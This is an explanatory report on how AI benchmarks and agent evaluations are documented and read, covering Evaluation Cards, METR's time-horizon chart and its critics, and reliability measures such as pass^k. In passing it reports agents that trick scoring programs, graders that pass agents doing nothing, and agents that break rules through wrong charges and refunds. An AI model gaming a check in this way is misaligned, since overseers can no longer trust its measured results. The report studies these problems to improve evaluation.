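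The software also calculates four signals, which correspond to concerns raised repeatedly in the interviews. The first, reproducibility, is whether an outsider has the settings needed to repeat a run. In the paper's version, the record must include the model's maximum output length and its temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words. For agents, the record must also include the scaffold, the evaluation plan, and the evaluation's limits.

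Completeness is how much of a 28-field form has been filled in for a benchmark, including its goals, scoring rules and intended uses. Most fields score 0 or 1, but a field with several parts earns partial credit, so one with two of its four parts filled in scores 0.5. All fields have equal weight:

completeness = (sum of the 28 field scores) / 28

Provenance covers whether the model's developer, an independent party or both together reported a result, and whether anyone else has reported it too. Comparability depends on how much reported scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ. The software flags differences of more than 5% of the metric's scale, whether between organisations or between one organisation's setups. If the developer of the office agent reported 60% and an independent laboratory reported 52%, the software would flag the gap and list any recorded settings that differed.

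The 5% threshold doesn't account for chance. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of passing each of the 150 office tasks, two identical evaluations would differ by more than five points about 38% of the time. A flag is therefore a reason for readers to look more closely, but it isn't evidence of a mistake.

Readers can view the same records in two ways. The research view names the missing settings and shows how widely the reported scores vary. The summary view, which is the default, explains in plain language that nobody documented how the testers prompted the model. It also has a short note on what each benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended readers. All the policy interviewees had wanted clear conclusions, because officials have little time to piece together technical details.

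However, the summary view ranks models on each benchmark using the median where a model has several results. Readers who know least about evaluation may therefore see a ranking that mixes different setups, although the site attaches warnings. The interviewees' feedback on the cards was mostly positive, but the designers have not yet systematically tested whether the cards help people draw better conclusions.

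### What is missing from the public record

The designers applied the system to about 102,000 results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic reproducibility field. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. When a model's developer and an independent evaluator both reported results on the same benchmark, the developers' records contained none of these basic settings, while the independent evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

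These figures cover only what reached the collection, which is less than what authors disclosed. Much of the data comes from leaderboards and evaluation software, so the collection may lack settings that authors reported in an appendix. Every agent benchmark result was missing the evaluation plan and limits, yet Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that the AgentBench paper gives its limits, which range from 8 to 35 turns depending on the environment. When a field is empty in every result, the collection's sources probably have no place to record it.

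The share of results with a reporting gap also depends on how a gap is defined. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* now lists eight items, including the scaffold's version and the number of attempts, and each applies only to relevant kinds of run. An item counts as disclosed if any one of several settings is present. Using this definition and a larger collection, the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* reports that 78% of results have a gap. The drop from 96.5% is therefore not evidence that reporting has improved. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* states that only about 3% of scores have complete documentation of their setup, while the newer figure implies 22%, so an official could quote either number in good faith.

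The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, equivalent to three of the 28 fields. This figure mainly reflects how many benchmarks the designers had processed with Auto-BenchmarkCards, their software for generating documentation cards from existing sources. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a card from it, so the median fell among those without one. Among the benchmarks with results for OpenAI's GPT-5, those with a card scored 93% and the rest scored 11%. MMLU-Pro, which has a card, had 26 of its 28 fields filled in. The low median is therefore better evidence that documentation is rarely available in a standard form than that authors rarely write it.

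The third figure, on independent confirmation, is that 98.2% of 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark had results from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, 94 of 181 groups of scores exceeded the 5% threshold for disagreement. For example, three organisations' scores for GPT-5 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and a reader who saw only one of them would have no reason to suspect that the others differed.

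Some of these results depend on whether the software correctly matches different names for the same benchmark. When the designers checked samples of 200 names, it had identified 98.3% of models correctly but only 77.4% of benchmarks. Counting one benchmark as two hides the fact that two organisations tested the same thing, while merging two benchmarks creates false disagreements. The true share of pairs with a single source may therefore be somewhat below 98.2%, but these errors are too few to suggest that independent confirmation is common.

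### Whether people will complete the forms

A standard form is useful only if people fill it in, and so far they often haven't. Reuel and colleagues found that almost none of the 24 benchmarks they examined included standardised metadata. Model cards are much more common, but they often contain little. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* describes a 2024 analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The cards varied widely in quality, and the sections on evaluation and limitations were among the least often completed.

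Authors may not complete a standard form because of the effort involved. Shimorina and Belz (2022) designed a detailed datasheet for experiments in which people judge the output of language systems, and they acknowledge that filling it in takes substantial work. Authors may also have reasons to leave certain fields empty. Moghadasi and Ghaderi speculate that agent papers omit costs because the figures would make the results look expensive.

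The number of competing forms adds to the problem. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme separate from Evaluation Cards despite the similar name, and Pattnayak and Bhatia offer a third called ReproEvalCard. A standard form saves readers time because they know where to look, but not if every team picks a different one. *Evaluation Cards* acknowledges that another standard by itself would not help, and so provides software to combine existing records.

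They reduce the effort by automating most of the work. The system converts records from common evaluation programs and adds the automatically generated benchmark cards. The run data comes from a shared repository described in *Every Eval Ever* (2026). The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains that contributors can also send their results to Hugging Face, where the score appears on the model's page with a link to the full record. This gives contributors some reward. For two open-source agent programs, Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote additions of about 30 lines each that save the details at the end of every run. They also suggest that leaderboards accept such files and show which fields each entrant disclosed.

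The designers of these forms also leave most fields optional. Sokol and colleagues tell authors to complete only the sections that apply, since a mathematics test may have nothing to report under privacy. Evaluation Cards gives no grades or pass marks, and the EvalEval Coalition treats an empty field as "a claim not made" and never fills it with an estimate. Optional fields make the forms easier to complete, but they also let authors omit embarrassing facts. Readers will see the empty fields but can infer little from them, because nearly every other record has some too.

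Automation works best for settings that the software already has, such as the temperature, the number of attempts and the tokens used. It can't recover an analysis that nobody did. For example, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist's reporting items include the likely effect of unavoidable flaws, which authors have to estimate themselves. The checks on Auto-BenchmarkCards also test only whether the generated statements are accurate, not whether they include the most important facts. A card could correctly state that a benchmark covers only English but omit that its grader passes agents that do nothing. Sokol and colleagues used a safer procedure in their own study, in which software drafted the cards and the benchmarks' authors reviewed them.

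### When a well-documented benchmark measures the wrong thing

Even a complete and accurate form doesn't show that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Reuel and colleagues left construct validity out of their scoring because judging it would require detailed analysis by experts in each subject. Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that a paper could earn full marks even if its authors used the wrong benchmark for their question or a model trained on the test. Evaluation Cards has no separate field for contamination. Authors can mention it under limitations, but that free text doesn't affect the completeness score.

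A company could therefore advertise a high completeness score as proof that its evaluation is good. Evaluation Cards acknowledges this risk and says that its designers can't fully prevent it. They chose not to award grades partly for this reason, but readers can easily mistake a percentage for a grade.

Better documentation may also have little influence on which benchmarks people use. BetterBench gave its lowest score, 5.5 out of 15, to the popular MMLU, and gave 11.0 to GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When Anthropic announced Claude 3, it reported results on both without mentioning the difference in quality. This shows that weak documentation had not kept MMLU from becoming popular, but not that companies ignore such ratings, because the announcement came before BetterBench.

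τ-bench illustrates both the weakness and the value of disclosure. A full list of its settings would not have told an airline that agents could pass tasks by doing nothing. But Zhu and colleagues could discover this because the tasks and the grader's code were public. Disclosure lets outsiders do the validation that authors skipped, provided that somebody has the time and skill to do it. The office manager has neither, and would benefit only if the findings appeared beside the score.

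## The view that a simple headline measure is worth publishing despite misreadings

Most people who hear about a benchmark will never read its paper or look up the settings behind its scores. They will remember one number or chart, if anything. Some researchers therefore think authors should choose that number carefully and publish it, even though some readers will misunderstand it. A score of 60% on an office benchmark means little to someone who hasn't seen the tasks, and it stops being informative once agents pass nearly all of them. A measure in everyday units is easier to grasp and can stay useful for longer.

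The best-known example is the time-horizon chart from METR, a research non-profit. For each major AI model, it shows the length of task that the model completes about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the idea. METR had noticed that agents struggled more with long sequences of actions than with single steps, so task length seemed a natural measure of difficulty. METR also warned at the time that agents couldn't reliably do even the work of a remote executive assistant, and that the chart's link to real-world effects was unclear.

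The chart became famous anyway. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the New York Times compared it to Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. They also say it helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US senator Bernie Sanders.

### From human times to a 50% horizon

METR first estimates how long each task takes a person. The January 2026 version of its task suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take about a second and the longest about 30 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2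 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's figure instead.

Each agent then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each run pass or fail. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current results, staff also check for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program.

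The last step is to fit a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for the probability p that an agent completes a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

For each agent, METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit that agent's passes and failures. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten hours to twenty. METR gives each task in a family of n similar tasks a weight of 1/√n so that large families don't dominate the result.

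The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. At 80% success, the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so β(ln h − ln t) must equal ln 4. Solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a slope of 0.6. Its 80% horizon is 10 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about one hour. With a slope of 1, it would be two and a half hours. Two agents with the same headline number can therefore differ greatly in the length of task they complete 80% of the time. The slope of 0.6 is realistic, since in March 2026 METR estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at little more than one.

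A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon, so the figure doesn't mean that the model has an even chance on each one. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed ones.

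All this assumes that tasks which take people longer are also harder for agents. On METR's tasks they usually are. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty for AI models from the models' results alone, and found that difficulty rose closely with the logarithm of human time (an R² of 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect fit). But the tasks range from seconds to many hours, and a close fit over such a wide range is weak evidence of which of two tasks of similar length is harder. Other benchmarks may not show the pattern. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price did not predict whether a model could do it, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved.

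*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's time-horizon method to a collection of mathematical programming puzzles. The paper found the horizons useful for ranking models but warned against treating them as fixed properties of a model, because they depend on which tasks and human times are used.

### What METR tells readers not to conclude

In January 2026, METR published a note by Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, on what the chart does not show. Kwa still believed the core results but thought many people overstated their precision and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't fully support.

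The note's first correction is that a time horizon measures how much human labour an AI can replace, at a 50% success rate, not how long the AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it much faster than people do, so an agent with a five-hour horizon may never have worked for five hours.

METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa wrote that the true value could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5, and that it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. People who follow the chart closely are still likely to ask about that difference each time a new model comes out.

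Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for tasks where the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At those ratios, a 10-hour horizon on software tasks would correspond to 6 to 15 minutes of screen-based work. An office manager whose agent has to click through a calendar would need the figure for screen-based work.

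A horizon of ten hours also doesn't mean that people can hand over every task shorter than that. Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to notice. METR can't currently measure how long a task can be before success drops below 99%. Kwa estimates that this would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, almost all free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no agent could reach 99% at any length, so every agent's 99% horizon would be zero.

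METR answers similar questions from readers on its web page. It explains that the people it timed had little background knowledge of the projects, so a two-hour task would take a new hire or freelancer two hours and an experienced employee less. It also explains that an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't score. METR found that agents performed much worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

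### Corrections and the limits of the task suite

METR has also revised the chart. In January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. But the benchmark was nearly saturated by early March, as METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. A penalty on steep slopes had made every curve a little too shallow, which exaggerated the horizons of the strongest agents. These agents pass most tasks in the suite, so most of their data lie on the upper part of the curve, and a shallower curve falls from there to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

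In its account of the correction, METR also reports that a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes failed very short tasks. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Without the failures on easy tasks, the best-fitting curve stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, so it crosses 50% sooner. A reader who sees only the 50% horizon could therefore mistake an improvement in reliability for a decline.

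Cotra doesn't take the 12 hours literally and gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the same model. The suite has few very long tasks, and METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. On 8 May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice next to the chart saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the existing tasks. Readers are more likely to see the notice there than in an appendix.

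### How people misread the chart

Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's technical staff, told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. The journalist Derek Thompson, who quotes the remark, spoke to METR employees and listed major misunderstandings, but still thinks a careful reading of the graph gives the clearest picture of where AI is heading.

People often mistake the horizon for a general measure of how good AI is. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) reported that, according to METR, AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. But the doubling applies to task length, not to the quality of the work or the success rate. With a slope of 0.6, an agent whose horizon doubles from five hours to ten raises its success rate from 50% to 60% on five-hour tasks, and from 72% to 80% on one-hour tasks.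 These improvements are real, but few people would call them twice as good.

Other misreadings omit the kind of task. In an early criticism, *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus acknowledged that the paper makes no claim about tasks in general but complained that social media posts about it did. It is just as easy to leave out the success rate. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported on a later version of the chart under a headline that would lead most people to expect the AI to succeed nearly every time.

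METR shares the blame with readers and reporters. In *Against the METR graph*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, Witkin points out that METR's own summary describes the chart as showing "the length of tasks AI agents can complete". That phrase also omits the success rate, and people are much more likely to repeat it than the definition in the paper. METR could have prevented that misreading by adding "half the time", though it could not have prevented every misreading.

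### The update of November 2026

By autumn 2026, the tasks had become too easy for leading models. On 20 November, METR released new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes some tasks that are more open-ended and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old suite.

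The horizon kept growing rapidly on tasks that a program can check. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold in a year.

Results were weaker on tasks where success depends on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluation design had still improved, with METR rating newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with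 "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Faisal's article, by contrast, states that no model met the standard on judgement-heavy work. Both articles report that the original chart showed a doubling every four months, whereas METR's summary gave about seven months for the whole period since 2019. A doubling time of 3.6 months looks like steady progress compared with four months, but like a sharp acceleration compared with seven. METR designed the measure to be simple, but it has become hard to report accurately now that it has several versions and trend lines.

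The split result also shows that a single number leaves out work that is hard to check. Companies can train models by trial and error on tasks with automatic checks, and progress on those tasks has been fast. Training a model this way to choose a good research direction is much harder, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was right. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, so the headline horizon will continue to describe the kind of work that suits AI best. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that extrapolations from the headline horizon greatly exceed what agents manage in real work.

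### Objections to the tasks and the human times

Witkin, who wrote the harshest detailed criticism of the chart, concludes that nobody can learn anything meaningful from it. One objection is that the tasks are unrealistic. The original paper scored tasks for "messiness", using 16 features that make real work harder, such as limited resources or a situation that changes while the agent works. On the messier half of the tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin thinks METR should have treated this as its main result.

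The 30% figure covers models released up to early 2025 and does not indicate what current agents can do. But it shows that the choice of tasks affected the headline number, and METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. A chart restricted to the messier tasks would have shown lower scores at the time, and perhaps a different trend.

Witkin mainly criticizes the human completion times. For the largest group of tasks in the original suite, METR had 286 successful attempts at 97 tasks, about three per task. It recruited participants mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so they could earn more by working slowly, although METR also offered bonuses for speed. Witkin assumes that the hourly rate lengthened the times but has no direct evidence that it did.

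There is better evidence that the participants' unfamiliarity with the work slowed them down. When METR compared them with its own engineers on problems from its software, the engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. A model that can do what takes a newcomer five hours might replace only an hour or less of an expert's time. An error of that size makes the headline number useless to an employer who wants to know how much of an experienced engineer's work an agent could take over, though it matters less to one who would otherwise hire a freelancer.

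Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR counts only people's successful attempts, but if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. A reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%.

Witkin also argues that models may have seen many of the tasks in training. By Witkin's count, at least 21 of 35 task families in the main group contained public tasks or solutions. METR later tested the effect by leaving out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the enlarged suite. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to about seven hours. Its lead over Claude Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came mostly from four long ones about AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained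 on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is just good at that kind of work. Under either explanation, a handful of tasks can greatly change a headline number.

### Why the trend is sturdier than any single value

Defenders of the chart often concede much of this but argue that the rate of growth matters more than the values. Kwa, for example, says the slope of the long-run trend is one of the most important things the paper set out to estimate.

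Suppose the horizon doubles every d months. If all the human times are too long by the same factor c, every horizon is too long by c as well, but the doubling time is still d. The horizon then reaches any given length d × log₂(c) months later. In its paper, METR considered the case where its measurements are off by a factor of ten. With a doubling time of seven months, that would delay each milestone by 7 × log₂(10), or about 23 months. That is a long delay in AI, but the overall forecast would still hold.

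The table shows how much different choices affect the 50% horizons. The first four results come from METR's analysis of its modelling assumptions and the last two from ErnestScribbler.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Drawing a different sample of tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Fitting other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower for recent models |
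| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower for recent models |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |
| Including failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |
| A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | A factor of 2.3 in either direction |

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Random errors in the human times, which METR's confidence intervals leave out, also mattered less than Witkin expected. Witkin predicted that the intervals for the human times would be enormous, but ErnestScribbler found that including these errors widened the intervals for the models' horizons by only 14%, presumably because errors on different tasks partly cancel out. In its own revision, METR added a third more tasks and still found a long-run doubling time of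 196 days.

Witkin anticipated the argument and answered that the errors may not be the same for short and long tasks. For example, METR's times could be right for one-hour tasks but twice as long as they should be for 16-hour tasks, because an expert would save more time on a big job. Measured growth from 1 to 16 hours is four doublings, which takes 28 months at seven months each. The true growth would then be from 1 to 8 hours, which is three doublings in 28 months, or more than nine months each. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a related problem, that METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, and asked METR for the data to check. Kwa passes on a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have estimated times, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

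The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI models. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore represents much less improvement than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold and look identical on the chart. The curve predicted results on tasks it had not been fitted to better than the straight line did, on all 12 measures they used. It mainly changed the estimates for older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates fell outside METR's confidence intervals.

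They do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated each model's general ability on the tasks without converting it into hours, and after rescaling, the results almost matched METR's published horizons. This supports the chart as a record of progress but casts some doubt on its units. They see no reason to expect the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay the same beyond 30 hours, a range that includes the week-long tasks in the November update.

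The doubling time also depends on which years an analyst includes. In the original paper, extending the long-run trend gave a horizon of one working month (167 hours) in 2030. Starting from a horizon of one working week (40 hours) in autumn 2026, reaching 167 hours would take about seven months with a doubling time of 3.6 months, and about 14 months with a doubling time of seven months. The trend barely changes when analysts process the same data differently, but that doesn't guarantee it will continue at the same speed.

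### What officials would have without the chart

The strongest argument for this view is that officials will make decisions about AI whether or not they have a good number, and without the time horizon many would rely on company announcements. Companies choose which benchmarks to highlight, and most of those they highlighted in 2025 appeared in only one company's releases. METR is independent of the companies and has applied broadly the same method to models released since 2019. Officials can see from its chart that agents have gone from tasks of a few seconds to tasks of many hours, which a list of percentages on different tests would not show.

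The Epoch Capabilities Index is another way to track progress over many years. It combines the results of many benchmarks into one score and covers more kinds of work than METR's chart, but its points have no everyday meaning. According to Nguyen and Fithian, anchoring a measure to human time makes it easier to interpret but harder to extend to other benchmarks.

A number in clear units also lets people find out that their predictions were wrong. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being under 15 hours. Within weeks, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, and Cotra publicly concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative. Someone who had predicted only "rapid progress" would have had no reason to revise the prediction. The new estimate had a wide interval and needed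 to be treated with caution, but it still gave Cotra and others a specific figure to debate.

No one has tested whether officials make better decisions with the chart than without it, and a vivid number can do harm if people trust it too much. Witkin thinks the field should abandon the chart and look for better information. A reader who replied to the article thought that the chart clearly contains some information, so it would be more useful to ask how much it should change people's minds and to write down predictions that could settle the disagreement.

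Whether a headline number is useful despite its errors depends on the decision it informs. An official deciding how soon to prepare for agents that can do a month's work can tolerate large errors. An error of a factor of 2.3 would shift the date by about four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or eight if it is seven months, and preparations for a new law often take longer than that. An official deciding whether an agent may process benefit claims can learn almost nothing from the chart, because the work is different and failing half the time would be unacceptable. Authors can make it less likely that the chart is misread this way by putting the success rate and the kind of task in its title, so that both are still there when somebody shares a screenshot.

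## The view that deployment decisions need evidence beyond benchmarks

An official deciding whether an agent may process benefit claims needs to know how often it will get the office's claims wrong, who will notice, how much harm the mistakes will do, and what the agent and its supervision will cost. A benchmark paper can't provide this information, because it depends on the office as much as on the agent. If the paper includes a caveat saying so, the official learns only that the evidence is missing. People who hold this view think somebody has to collect that evidence before any deployment, however carefully the paper is worded.

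*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the company Scale AI, treats capability and readiness as different questions. Whether an agent that gets 80% of cases right is ready depends on whether staff can pick out the wrong 20% and how much the checking costs.

### Evaluating a model and choosing a product

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction. Researchers testing whether a new training method works need a measure that stays the same over time, so they have good reason to ignore prices, which fall and differ between providers. But someone choosing a product needs to know the current price.

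Kapoor and colleagues compared three elaborate agents with some very simple strategies on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One strategy reran a model up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, until its program passed the example tests. It was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent, and LATS, one of the elaborate agents, cost more than 50 times as much. The models are now old, but a buyer who looked only at accuracy could still pay far more for no gain in accuracy.

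NovelQA, a benchmark of questions about novels, shows why a caveat isn't enough. The model gets all the questions about a book at once, so if it reads the whole book, it processes it only once. Real readers would ask one question at a time, and the model would have to process the book again for each. The alternative is retrieval, in which software finds the relevant passages and gives the model only those. Kapoor and colleagues found the two approaches about equally accurate. Retrieval cost half as much under NovelQA's procedure, but less than a twentieth as much when the questions came separately. NovelQA's creators never claimed that it was suitable for choosing products, but a buyer who read a warning that it wasn't would still not have known how much less retrieval costs when questions come separately.

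The paper also asks benchmark authors to hold out some tasks, keeping them from developers until the test. The broader the claim, the more these tasks should differ from the published ones. For a claim about booking flights, they could hold out a booking site with a new layout. For a claim about using the web in general, they need kinds of tasks that developers haven't seen. Only eight of 33 agent benchmarks had suitable hold-outs or planned to add them. Three of those eight were among the 18 benchmarks that covered a whole domain, such as web browsing. These counts involve some guesswork, because many papers didn't make clear how general their benchmark was meant to be.

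STeP, then the top agent on WebArena with a score of 35.8%, illustrates the risk. Its developers had written procedures specifically for the benchmark's tasks. For example, to open a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, the agent added "/user/" and the name to the web address. This would stop working if the site changed its address format. The developers did nothing wrong, since they were openly studying tasks known in advance. But a company that chose STeP from the leaderboard to work on other websites would have got worse results than it expected.

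### Succeeding every time

An average score also hides whether an agent succeeds on the same tasks each time. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the chance that an agent passes a task in all of k attempts. If an agent attempts each task n times and passes c times, the estimate is:

pass^k = average over all tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts in which every attempt passed. Suppose an agent passes a task in 6 of 10 attempts. Both attempts passed in 15 of the 45 possible pairs, so the estimate of pass^2 is one third. Squaring the observed 60% gives 36%, which is too high on average because random variation in the observed rate raises the expected value of its square. To estimate pass^8, a team needs at least eight attempts at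 every task.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. Two hypothetical agents on the 150 office tasks show how far the measures can diverge. Agent A always passes the same 90 tasks and fails the other 60. Agent B has a 60% chance of passing any task on each attempt.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 60% | 60% |
| pass^8 | 60% | 0.6⁸ = 1.7% |
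| pass@8 | 60% | 1 − 0.4⁸ = 99.9% |

The office manager could learn which tasks agent A can't do and leave those to staff. With agent B, somebody would have to check every result. But if checking is quick and a failed attempt does no harm, agent B is more useful, because it will eventually complete almost any task.

Real agents fall between these extremes, but the differences are still large. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5's average success rate was about nine points higher than Kimi-K3's (66.5% compared with 57.4%), but the share of tasks it passed in all 20 attempts was about 30 points higher (47.5% compared with 17.6%). In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, the better model depends on the measure. GPT-6 Astra fully solved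 15 tasks on all five runs and Claude Opus 5.5 solved nine, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved 47 tasks at least once and GPT-6 Astra solved 36.

The simulated customers in τ-bench and in the benchmark by Li and colleagues may give different answers on different attempts, which may cause some of the inconsistency. A high pass^k also doesn't prove that the grader works, as the do-nothing agent on τ-bench showed.

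### Other parts of reliability

Two of the Princeton researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, later worked with others on a fuller account of reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and divided reliability into four parts, with twelve measures in total:

- Consistency is whether the agent gets the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task.
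- Robustness is whether it still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong.
- Safety, in the narrow sense used here, is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

They measure consistency of results by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that passed, and averaging over the tasks. Agent A scores 1. Agent B's true value is 0.04, but its estimate from only five attempts per task would average about 0.23, so testing with few attempts makes an erratic agent look more consistent than it is. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so readers need the success rate as well.

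The team tested 15 models on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and on 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the rest because other researchers had found errors in them. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, and on GAIA hardly at all. Most models handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the team reworded the instructions. The newest models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

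These results come from two benchmarks with one scaffold each. The newest models tested were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and their makers have since released better ones. The overall reliability score also depends on which measures the team chose and how it weighted them. The score excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say one way they could be wrong is that agents become accurate enough for reliability to stop being a separate concern. They estimate that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% for this to happen. That is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the right threshold depends on the work. At 99.9%, an office that handles 10,000 benefit claims a month would still get about ten wrong. That might be fewer than its current staff get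 wrong, or it might be unacceptable if the ten people lose their income and nobody notices.

### Agent benchmarks and public-sector needs

*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, January 2026) examines how much officials can learn from existing benchmarks. Its criteria come from research on public administration and automation. A benchmark should test a whole process in which later steps depend on earlier ones, because past failures of automated government often arose before or after the decision itself. Its tasks and data should be realistic, and the tasks should occur in the public sector or be subject to the same requirements. The benchmark's paper should report what the agent costs to run and some measure of fairness, such as whether it performs equally well in different languages.

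The team searched for papers on agent benchmarks and had a language model label 1,304 of them (the methods section gives 1,312). To check the labels, pairs of researchers read 54 papers, and the team revised the model's instructions until its answers were close enough to the researchers' answers.

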